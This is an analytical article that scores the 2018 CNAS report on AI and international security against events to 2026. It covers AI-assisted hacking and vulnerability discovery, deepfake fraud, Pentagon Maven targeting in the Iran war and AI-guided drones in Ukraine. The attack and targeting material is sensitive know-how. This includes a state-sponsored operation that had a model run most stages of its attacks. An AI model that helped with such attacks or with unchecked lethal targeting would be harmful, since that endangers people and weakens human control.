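# The 2018 CNAS report "Artificial Intelligence and International Security": its projections scored against events to December 2026

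## The report, its authors and how to score it

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense and foreign policy think tank in Washington, D.C., published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* on 10 July 2018. The report's six authors describe how artificial intelligence (AI) might change cyberattacks, propaganda, finance, war, intelligence work, border security and diplomacy. They also cover slower effects it might have on world politics through jobs, elections and public information. By December 2026, nearly eight and a half years later, a good part of the report could be checked against events, but some of it is worded too loosely for any event to confirm or refute.

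The main report was the second of three. On 19 June 2018 CNAS had issued a primer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), subtitled *What Every Policymaker Needs to Know*, in which Paul Scharre and Michael C. Horowitz explained machine learning and the ways it fails. A companion report, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Horowitz, Elsa B. Kania, Gregory C. Allen and Scharre, followed on 25 July. (ProQuest's catalogue lists the same text, under Horowitz, Kania and colleagues (2018), a week earlier, but this doesn't affect the scoring.) The companion deals with the balance of power between states: what national power will depend on as AI spreads, how China, India and Russia were placed, and what the U.S. government should do. The main report has only a few paragraphs on how economic upheaval can move power from one country to another, though the overlap in authors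 makes it easy to credit it with the companion's arguments.

The three texts seem to have been written as one manuscript and then divided. In a preface to the primer, Robert O. Work says it will discuss strategic competition and AI's indirect effects, but it covers neither. The companion refers to safety concerns "outlined in a previous section", but only the primer covers them in full. It therefore makes sense to score the main report and the companion together, as long as each claim is attributed to the report in which it appeared.

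Work also explains in his preface that the series was background for a CNAS task force on AI and national security, meant to give it "the intellectual vector". The task force, which he co-chaired with Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, would discuss how to keep the United States ahead in AI research, how government could use AI, how to use it safely and how to prepare for its misuse.

CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing* (2018), from the launch that March, lists Work as CNAS's senior counselor for defense and Scharre as a senior fellow and the task force's executive director. Work had previously been deputy secretary of defense. Horowitz was an associate director at Perry World House, a global affairs center at the University of Pennsylvania, when he published *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that May.

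CNAS's web page and the credits in the other two reports list the main report's six authors as Horowitz, Scharre, Allen, Kara Frederick, Anthony Cho and Edoardo Saravalle, in that order. Frederick worked in CNAS's Technology and National Security Program, and CNAS now lists Allen as a former adjunct senior fellow in the same program. Saravalle was a researcher in CNAS's program on energy, economics and security, which fits the main report's long passage on dirty money. CNAS gives only a later post for Cho, at the National Security Council. Kania, who joined for the companion report, had written a November 2017 CNAS study of the Chinese military's plans for AI.

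### What the main report covers

The first half of the main report takes government functions one by one. The cybersecurity passage covers software that finds flaws in other software and phishing messages that a machine tailors to each victim. The information security passage covers targeted propaganda and the tools for filtering it. The finance passage covers money laundering, where banks' current rules produce many false alarms and a system that learns from data might produce fewer. For the military, the report lists sensing, jamming, decoys, tactics and command, along with routine but expensive work such as maintenance and accounting. Intelligence agencies would get help sorting data, border guards would get automated surveillance, and diplomats would get translation and better protection for their compounds.

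The second half covers effects outside defense ministries' control. According to the report, if machines take over routine work, displaced workers may turn to populist or nationalist politics, and a weaker economy cannot pay for a leading military. Forged recordings and personalized propaganda may also damage the shared facts on which democratic debate depends.

The authors call their applications "merely intended as illustrative examples" and say that nobody can predict how the information environment will evolve. The companion report also warns that "Forecasting is always difficult". These disclaimers limit what a score can mean, because a list of possibilities may serve a policymaker well even if half of them never happen, as long as preparing for them took few resources. But both reports also contain many sentences with "will" and "likely" in them, and the advice to the U.S. government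 relies on those sentences, so it is fair to score them.

### From sentences to claims

A scorer first reads both reports from start to finish and writes down every statement about the future, including the boring ones. Starting from the lines people remember would bias the total, since people mostly remember predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong. A repeated prediction counts only once. The main report brings up AI forgery under six headings, for example, and six entries would give that idea too much weight.

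The scoring also excludes descriptions of 2018, such as the statement that Project Maven, a Pentagon program, already used neural networks to classify drone video. It excludes forecasts quoted from other people too, which removes nearly all the numbers. The McKinsey Global Institute's middle estimate was 400 million jobs displaced by 2030, and its highest was 800 million. Carl Benedict Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford thought 47 percent of U.S. workers might be at risk by about 2030. Forrester, a research firm, expected 24.7 million jobs lost and 14 million created by 2027. CNAS quoted these figures to show how far the experts disagreed and endorsed none of them, so their accuracy should not affect its score.

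One borderline case is the projection that automation would probably hit the youngest American workers hardest. "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" reached it by matching McKinsey's estimates for each sector with official data on the ages of that sector's workers. The inputs came from elsewhere, but the inference is the report's own, so it stays in the scoring.

The scoring also excludes the eleven recommendations at the end of the companion, which range from immigration policy to export controls. Whether Washington follows them has no bearing on whether a prediction was right.

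For each claim that survives, the scorer notes the deadline, the threshold and the hedge word ("will", "likely", "could" or "may"), which shows how firmly the authors committed themselves. Most claims have only a hedge word. A "could" claim cannot fail. One attack would confirm the main report's remark that "Opponents could use AI to manipulate markets or destabilize currencies", but a century without one would not refute it. A hit on a "could" claim should therefore count for much less than a hit on a "will" claim.

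A prediction that something "will" happen, with no date, has a milder form of the same defect, since it can always come true later. The intended timescale helps a little. According to the primer, the AI revolution "will take decades to unfold", and Horowitz's May article looks two decades ahead. Slow progress by 2026 is therefore weak evidence against an undated prediction, and only events that go the other way can refute one.

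A list of scenarios should not earn credit just because one of them looks prescient. The main report offers six economic futures for a nation, from abundance for everyone to mass unemployment, with rising inequality and a generation of dislocation in between. Together they cover such a wide range of outcomes that at least one was bound to look prescient.

### Fixing the test and giving the verdict

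Before weighing any evidence, the scorer writes down what would make a projection fail. For example, the main report projects that language processing will lower language barriers between countries. That projection would fail if governments and their foreign audiences still needed human translators for everyday text about as much in 2026 as in 2018.

Anyone scoring the report in 2026 already knows what happened. That makes it easy to invent a threshold the report never set, and scorers tend to put it just below the actual outcome if they like the authors, or just above it if they don't. The best safeguard is to base each test only on the 2018 wording, as a skeptical reader would have understood it that July.

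Five verdicts are available.

- Right: things turned out as the claim describes, by its deadline if it has one and otherwise by December 2026.
- Right in direction but wrong in detail: the change came, but at a different time or scale, or by a different route, from the one in the text.
- Wrong: the deadline passed without the event, or events went the other way.
- Undecided: the test is clear, but the evidence is missing or mixed.
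- Cannot be scored: the wording is too vague for any evidence to settle it.

The second verdict is the easiest to misuse. Hardly anyone in 2018 expected AI to matter less in any field, so almost any statement that it would matter more was right in direction. The verdict is informative only where the opposite direction was plausible at the time.

A "could" claim with a clear test is right once somebody has done the thing in question, wrong if someone shows that it cannot be done, and undecided otherwise.

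The last step is to check whether the claim was already common when CNAS published it. The answer doesn't change the verdict, only how much foresight the claim showed. Two earlier texts are used for comparison. One is a 2017 study by Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. As summarized in CNAS (2018), Allen and Chan call machine learning and AI a turning point in the use of automation in warfare, compare them with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, and propose three policy goals: preserving the U.S. lead, supporting peaceful use and reducing the risk of catastrophe.

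The other is Horowitz's May 2018 article, which overlaps heavily with the companion. Both liken AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and both conclude that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Both use the example of the Royal Navy, which invented the aircraft carrier but used it to spot targets for battleships and lost the advantage to Japan and the United States. Horowitz's article also discusses machines speeding up combat and swarms of cheap drones threatening expensive ships and aircraft. Like the CNAS reports, it deals with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

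This pair has a weakness as a baseline because Allen and Horowitz each wrote one of the comparison texts and then helped write both CNAS reports, so a match may only show that they were repeating themselves. A match proves that the idea was not new in July 2018, but not that it was widespread. The sources in Horowitz's footnotes are better evidence of how widespread an idea was. His sources on combat at machine speed include a 2015 speech by Work and a 2017 article on "hyperwar" by John R. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, so that idea at least had been circulating in Washington for some time.

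### Why there is no Brier score

Forecasting researchers usually prefer a number to a verdict, and the standard one is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and the outcome o is 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(p − o)²

and lower is better. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A guess of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Over many forecasts one takes the average.

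The attraction of the rule is that it rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of the event is q. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q, so overstating or understating one's confidence leads to a worse score on average.

Scoring forecasts this way requires a stated probability and an outcome that people can agree on by some date. Neither CNAS report attaches a probability of its own to any claim. The main report comes closest with its forecast of how soon deepfakes would fool an untrained audience, which has a deadline and the word "likely". A scorer could turn "likely" into a number, but the score would then mostly reflect the number chosen. At 60 percent, a correct forecast scores 0.16 and a failed one 0.36. At 90 percent, the scores are 0.01 and 0.81.

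The lead author, Horowitz, was familiar with quantified forecasting. His curriculum vitae (Horowitz 2024) lists a 2019 paper, written with Dustin Tingley, Philip Tetlock and others, on why some teams do better than others at geopolitical forecasting. The CNAS reports probably lack probabilities because think tank papers of this kind rarely include them.

### A claim that cannot be scored

The main report's passage on intelligence contains an example of a claim that cannot be tested. The report says AI "may even transform verification of human reporting" through better systems for matching brain scans to thoughts, which would have major implications for counter-intelligence and interrogation. Verifying human reporting means finding out whether people who give information to intelligence agencies, such as agents and defectors, are telling the truth.

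The verdict on this sentence is "cannot be scored". It has no date, and "may even" suggests a low probability without giving one. The main problem is that the text sets no threshold for "transform". A generous scorer could count a laboratory reconstructing words from brain scans and mark the claim right, while a strict one could require intelligence services to scan their sources routinely, find no sign of that, and mark the claim wrong. "Undecided" would not fit, because it implies that future evidence could settle the matter, and nobody can say what that evidence would be.

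A testable version of the projection might be a 5 percent probability that, by the end of 2025, at least one government will have publicly acknowledged using AI analysis of brain scans to decide whether to believe a human source. The forecast would score 0.0025 if no government had acknowledged this by then, and 0.9025 if one had. Even this version tests only what governments admit to, and an intelligence service that had such a method would have good reason to keep it secret.

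## Cyberattacks, forged media and propaganda

Most of CNAS's claims about hacking and forgery are easier to test than its sentence on brain scans, because the main report specifies who would gain, which kinds of attack would spread and, in one case, a deadline.

### Attackers with little skill

In the main report, CNAS expected AI to help "script kiddies", people who run attack code written by others because they can't write their own. It wrote that narrow AI "will increase the capabilities available to such actors", which would make attacks easier for individuals and small groups and let all attackers operate at a larger scale. This prediction would be wrong if AI had mainly helped people who were already skilled.

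The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) compares requests from 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 67.3 percent used AI for preparatory tasks such as writing malware, but only 6.5 percent used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The number of different techniques users tried varied little with skill, from an average of about 16 among the least skilled to about 20 among the most skilled.

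The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain that the rating adds up points for the attacker's profile, the help the model gave, and the observed or potential damage. It measures how worrying a case looks, and malware that nobody used can still earn points.

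Anthropic chose these cases, wrote the scoring rule and applied it. It picked accounts that its analysts knew enough about to classify, and those may not resemble the rest. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they have no comparable count from before attackers had language models. The user with the maximum score was a state-sponsored spying operation rather than an amateur, and it had Claude carry out most stages of its attacks with little human input.

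The report correctly projected that AI would extend what unskilled attackers could attempt, but that alone earns it little credit. It was wrong in detail, because CNAS had planned for narrow AI and the help came from general-purpose models.

### Machines that find flaws

Fuzzing is an old way to find vulnerabilities in which a tester feeds a program randomly altered inputs until one makes it crash. The main report described neural networks that learn which alterations are worth trying, and said the approach "will be useful" for both defense and attack. It also discussed the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had autonomous machines hack one another and patch themselves. Those machines ran on hand-written rules, but CNAS thought machine learning "would likely play a much larger role" in a new contest.

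DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, is the closest later equivalent of the 2016 contest. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the 2016 machines competed on custom-built programs, whereas the new systems searched real open-source software, written in C and Java, for flaws that the organizers had planted. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 flaws that had not been planted.

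Sources disagree about what share of the flaws that was. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, put the number of planted flaws at 70, which makes 54 finds 77 percent. The administrator later recounted and got 63, so DARPA corrected the figure to 86 percent. The patching rate went from 61 to 68 percent in the same way. (DARPA's page describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80 percent.)

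The often quoted cost of about $152 is the average per completed task, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a judgment on a bug report or a bundle linking these. Finding and then fixing a flaw took at least two tasks.

Machine learning clearly mattered more than in 2016, though partly by design, since each team received $50,000 in credits for language models. The final ranking is some evidence that the models helped. The two teams that Zhang and colleagues describe as relying on fuzzing to find flaws, with language models in a supporting role at most, finished sixth and seventh. But the runner-up, Trail of Bits, used language models only where traditional tools fell short. Seven teams are too few to settle how much the models contributed, but the projection was right.

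The claim that AI would find flaws for both attackers and defenders was also correct. Google's researchers saw hackers getting better at using AI to study patches and attack the flaws they reveal (Greig 2026, *Google*). AI found flaws for defenders in much larger numbers in 2026.

### Project Glasswing and the flood of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The aim was to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities found in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

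Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and has published some of the results. By 2 November, its dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629, about one in eight.

Critics saw a failure in the low number of patches. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no figures. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, known as CVEs. These made up about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited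 only two of them. Earlier, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way.

Some of these criticisms are stronger than others. The gap in severity ratings is a real problem because it means maintainers get alarming reports about middling bugs. VulnCheck takes its count of 217 fixes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard gives 629. VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2 percent figure because so many findings were duplicates, but Anthropic counts duplicates as valid because the bug is real even if someone else reported it first. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders can see only the open-source part. Anthropic's public figures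 and those of its critics both leave out fixes that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own code.

The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to about 109,300 newly published flaws in 2026 by 5 December, more than double the roughly 47,800 in all of 2025. That count is near the top of the range a forum of security teams forecast in February, which had a median of 59,427 for the year and a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). Some of the increase came from catalogers widening their coverage and adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

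Attacks grew more slowly than disclosures of software flaws. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the U.S. government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent. Google's count shows a similar pattern, with 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

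CNAS did not foresee that fixing flaws would become the bottleneck. The main report mentions patching as another task for machines, in the 2016 contest and in a Pentagon program called Project Voltron. It came closest when it noted that many attacks exploit old, well-known flaws that designers "have simply failed to secure", but it did not discuss who would repair them or how fast. It proposed automated testing before release, which would find more flaws.

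By May 2026 Anthropic said the slow steps were checking, reporting and patching flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to send fewer reports. Writing the patch may not be the slow part, since it took 45 minutes in DARPA's contest. A serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, because people had to confirm it, design a fix and make sure that nothing else broke. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors for the work, and that a run of outages in November suggested hurried patches were breaking things. The main report made no claim about this, so there is nothing to score, but a policymaker who relied on it would have had little reason to pay for more maintainers.

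### Phishing by phone and video

According to the main report, realistic forgeries "will expand the phishing attack space" from email to phone calls and video meetings. This projection was right. In a case reported in February 2024, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call with a forged chief financial officer. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites this case along with widespread phone scams that use cloned voices.

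The amount of money involved is harder to determine. *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that total for 2025, and *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* (Sohail, 2026) puts U.S. losses to all AI-related scams at close to $1 billion. Americans reported losing about $20.9 billion to all online crime in 2025, according to TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026), which would make AI's share a little under 5 percent. The true share could be much higher, because victims who never notice a forgery can't report it. These totals cover AI scams through any channel, so they don't show how many involved a call.

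### The forecast with a deadline

CNAS wrote in July 2018 that deepfakes still looked and sounded "noticeably wrong even to untrained individuals". It projected that they were "likely less than five years away" from fooling the untrained ear and eye, which set a deadline of July 2023.

Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as fooling people. If it means that ordinary listeners often mistake a fake for the real thing, the technology may have reached this level within about a year of the forecast. In a 2021 study by Müller and colleagues, 472 people recognized 72.9 percent of the fake clips, which 13 speech systems had produced for a 2019 collection. Mai and colleagues found a similar accuracy of 73 percent for English and Mandarin speech in 2023, and training the listeners barely helped.

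If fooling people means reducing them to guesswork, those results count against the forecast, because listeners did far better than the 50 percent that guessing would give. A 2024 review of 56 studies by Diel and colleagues makes this less certain. It put overall accuracy across different media at only 55.5 percent, with audio the easiest to judge at 62 percent. Müller and Choong, who summarize all these studies, also cite a 2022 study by Groh and colleagues in which 15,016 people judged videos about as well as software did.

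The lower threshold fits the 2018 wording better. CNAS contrasted fakes that anyone could spot with fakes "able to fool" people, and a forgery can fool many people without fooling half of them. Participants in the experiments were also warned to expect fakes, whereas people answering a phone call get no such warning. By the lower threshold, the forecast was right, though the evidence is stronger for fake audio than for visual fakes.

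If "likely" means 70 percent, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, and a miss would have scored 0.49. Neither score would be much evidence of the authors' judgment, because someone who says 70 percent about everything scores 0.09 whenever an event happens. Checking whether a forecaster's 70 percent forecasts come true 70 percent of the time requires many of them, and the main report has only one. It would take about 21 forecasts to bring the standard error of the hit rate, √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), down to 10 percentage points.

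### Experts, software and propaganda

The main report went further in its passage on "the end of truth", which warned that society "may be only a few years away" from forgeries that fool both expert examiners and detection systems. Software can still usually tell forged speech from real speech. Müller and Choong repeated the 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and 138 speech systems, and the detector they ran alongside was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent in 2021. Players who gave their own computer skills the top rating had a median accuracy of about 72 percent, but they were not forensic examiners.

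The detector's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the hardest fakes, because a forger can choose which tool to use. On fakes from language models adapted to produce speech, its accuracy fell to 83.7 percent. Müller and Choong also warn that detectors often fail on fakes from unfamiliar speech systems. They trained their own detector partly on internal data, and Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech. The verdict is undecided because forgeries sometimes beat the software, as they already did in 2021, but the evidence doesn't show that they usually do.

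Even an accurate detector is of limited use when forgeries are rare. If one recording in a thousand is fake and the detector misclassifies 5.5 percent of both fake and genuine recordings, then out of 100,000 recordings it would flag about 95 fakes and about 5,500 genuine ones.

The main report also states that the power to create and spread disinformation "too often" outpaces the tools that detect it. The statement is in the present tense, so strictly it describes 2018. Even if read as a projection, it cannot be scored, because "too often" sets no threshold. Detecting a cloned voice is also a different task from detecting a lie, which may be accompanied by genuine pictures.

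On elections, the main report said that actors "could" use AI for automated disinformation tailored to swing districts, "potentially resulting in election shaping". AI has since been used in campaigns. In 2024 the U.S. Federal Communications Commission proposed a $6 million fine against a political consultant for robocalls with a deepfaked voice. The case shows an attempt at influence by forgery, but not whether votes changed or whether anyone tailored the message to each listener, so this claim remains undecided.

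### Doubt about real recordings

The main report said AI "could weaken, if not end" the power of recordings to serve as proof, and it gave the Watergate tapes as an example of what might be lost. The repeated listening game relates more directly to this claim than to forgery itself. Players' accuracy on fake speech barely changed between 2021 and 2026, from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but the share of genuine clips they called fake rose from 27.3 to 35.9 percent.

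Müller and Choong conclude that people have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have simply grown more suspicious. Their own figures suggest otherwise. Players who were merely more suspicious would have caught more fakes, and these caught slightly fewer. Signal detection theory separates the two effects. Let H be the share of fakes called fake and F the share of real clips called fake. The ability to tell them apart is then

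d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The published averages give a d′ of about 1.21 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2026. So the players did get worse at telling real from fake, and they also leaned a little further toward answering "fake". The newer speech systems probably explain much of the decline, since players caught only 65.4 percent of fakes from commercial services and speech language models, against 74.9 percent from older designs.

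Either way, genuine recordings became less convincing. But the players were volunteers in an online game where half the clips were fake, and the real clips were not the same set as in 2021. Nobody told them who had made a recording or where it had been kept, which courts and newspapers usually ask. The Watergate tapes were proof as much because they came from Nixon's own recording system as because they sounded like him. A fair test would check whether judges, jurors or editors reject authentic recordings more often than they did in 2018, which a listening game can't do. The verdict is undecided, although the evidence leans toward "weaken" and none of it supports "end".

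| Claim | Report | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI lowers the bar for individuals and small groups | Main | Right in direction but wrong in detail | Unskilled users tried almost as many techniques as experts, but with general-purpose models (Anthropic) |
| AI finds vulnerabilities for attack and defense | Main | Right | Project Glasswing; hackers using AI to study patches (Greig) |
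| Machine learning matters more in a new Grand Challenge | Main | Right | AI Cyber Challenge, 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Phishing spreads to calls and video | Main | Right | $25 million video-call fraud; voice-cloning scams |
| Deepfakes fool untrained people by July 2023 | Main | Right, if "fool" means often | Listeners missed 27.1 percent of fakes in 2021 |
| Forgeries beat experts and detection systems | Main | Undecided | Detector at 94.5 percent overall, weaker on new systems (Müller and Choong) |
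| Disinformation outpaces detection | Main | Cannot be scored | "Too often" sets no threshold |
| Tailored AI disinformation shapes elections | Main | Undecided | Deepfaked robocalls in 2024, effect on votes unknown |
| Recordings lose their force as proof | Main | Undecided | Accuracy on real speech fell to 64.1 percent, but only in a game |

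## Military power and intelligence work

Most of the main report's claims about war and spying are about what AI "could" do, but CNAS made a few firmer predictions, writing that AI "will become increasingly important for command and control" and "will not replace human intelligence analysts".

### Project Maven since 2018

Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video program, was a year old in 2018. CNAS thought AI could go beyond classifying images to combine data from several intelligence sources and flag what deserved people's attention. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System now does this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes the system in detail. Gregory Allen co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 report. The CSIS paper relies partly on unpublished documents from Palantir,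 the company that builds the system, so its praise warrants some skepticism.

U.S. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. A person checks the label. The software then proposes and ranks the weapons that could hit the target. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

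In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, however. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

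The claim about fusing data was right. The firmer claim about command was also right, because officers now use Maven to choose weapons as well as find targets.

### Targeting in Iran and Gaza

The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI finished work in seconds that used to take hours or days, and that a human always made the final decision.

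CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven but gives no figure for the earlier maximum. It also cites an anonymous official who told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. Even if both figures are correct, the whole cycle from spotting a target to hitting it shrinks by much less. If analysis takes up a share f of the cycle and software makes it s times faster, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

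1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If analysis took half the total time, making it 50 times faster would only about double the overall speed, because aircraft would still have to fly to the target and crews would still have to load weapons.

Totals from U.S. officials suggest that other limits did matter. U.S. forces hit about 5,500 targets in the first 11 days and 13,000 in the first 38, or roughly 450 a day from the second day to the eleventh and 280 a day after that. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, so the later rate is uncertain, but the drop from the first day is clear. Air campaigns often open with a list of targets prepared in advance, so the drop doesn't prove that weapons ran short. But in September, Stanley questioned whether U.S. supply chains could support such a pace for months or years.

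On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. U.S. officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The building had once been part of a military complex. If the error came from an outdated record, faster processing would only have made the strike happen sooner. The public accounts don't show whether Maven proposed the target.

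Human approval may also mean very little at this speed. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many officers work in parallel, so each may have had longer. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in the Gaza war had often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a suspected militant by a system called Lavender. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants.

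There is little sign that faster targeting has changed who wins. Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war* (2026) described the outcome as still "far from certain" after 40 days of fighting. Marcus's *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* reports an unnamed diplomat's view that the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience and that AI had helped with operations but not with strategy. This evidence is thin, but it fits what Maven does, which is to find targets and match weapons to them, not to determine whether destroying those targets will make an enemy give in.

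### Drones that steer themselves

In Ukraine, AI mostly takes over at the end of a drone's flight. Once the drone has locked on to a target, software steers it for the last 100 to 1,000 meters, even if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link (Breaking Defense, 2025). When satellite navigation fails, some long-range drones also use AI to navigate by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

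The most cited hit rates, 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it, come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). If a drone hits with probability p, a unit needs 1/p drones per hit on average, so autonomous navigation cuts the number from between five and ten to fewer than two. This roughly agrees with the study's statement that one or two drones now do what previously took eight or nine. The study draws on interviews with officers and manufacturers, not controlled trials, and a "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable radius.

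Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026. By September 2026, Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, a medium-range model, in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, according to a defense source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). In NV's *Hornet vs Zebra*, an officer in one unit that flies Hornets says it now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. He credits the drone's low price and plentiful supply as well as its AI.

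How much people still control is harder to establish. The Hornet's manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, also makes a smaller drone called the Bumblebee, whose software proposes targets for a human to choose from. Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, cites a source close to the company who said the Bumblebee does not support fully autonomous target selection. Yet the defense publisher Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

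CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from June 2026, is inconsistent on the same point. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but later says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Part of the confusion comes from differing definitions. End-to-end autonomy means that a drone plans its own route, finds a target and decides how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that the weapon select and engage targets without further human action, and a Hornet in automatic mode may already meet it.

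CNAS wrote that machines with delegated authority "for certain actions" could react at the front without waiting for approval. That was right, because steering through jamming is one such action. CNAS was also right that combat would speed up, but less accurate about the causes. It expected the speed to come from robots, swarms and autonomous systems, with the strongest effect where machines fight machines, as in cyberspace. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, were still limited to small experiments in 2025, and a typical strike by one short-range drone still takes three to six people. Much of the added speed has come from software that helps people choose targets.

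CNAS also wrote that non-state groups "will also be able to harness" the technology. Armed groups from Yemen to the Sahel have used attack drones, but a drone with a pilot or a preset route needs no AI. Ukrainian companies build their guidance modules from cheap chips and open-source software, and soldiers learn to use them in a day or less, so the barrier to using AI guidance is probably low. This projection remains undecided until there is better evidence that such groups use AI guidance in combat.

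### Scharre on combat too fast for humans

In 2018 Scharre and his co-authors warned that automation might speed up combat "to the point where humans have less control over the conduct of war". The warning cannot be scored because they gave no date or measure of control. In a later interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Scharre described the end point, which some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", as the stage when combat outpaces human control and machines make most decisions. Commanders would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to step in.

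Scharre thinks competition could lead to machine control of combat even if no military wants it, because an enemy that makes worse but faster decisions puts pressure on everyone else to speed up. Stock exchanges can halt trading when algorithms cause a sudden crash, but armies at war have no equivalent. He also points out that warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s, so machine control would be expanding from a limited existing use.

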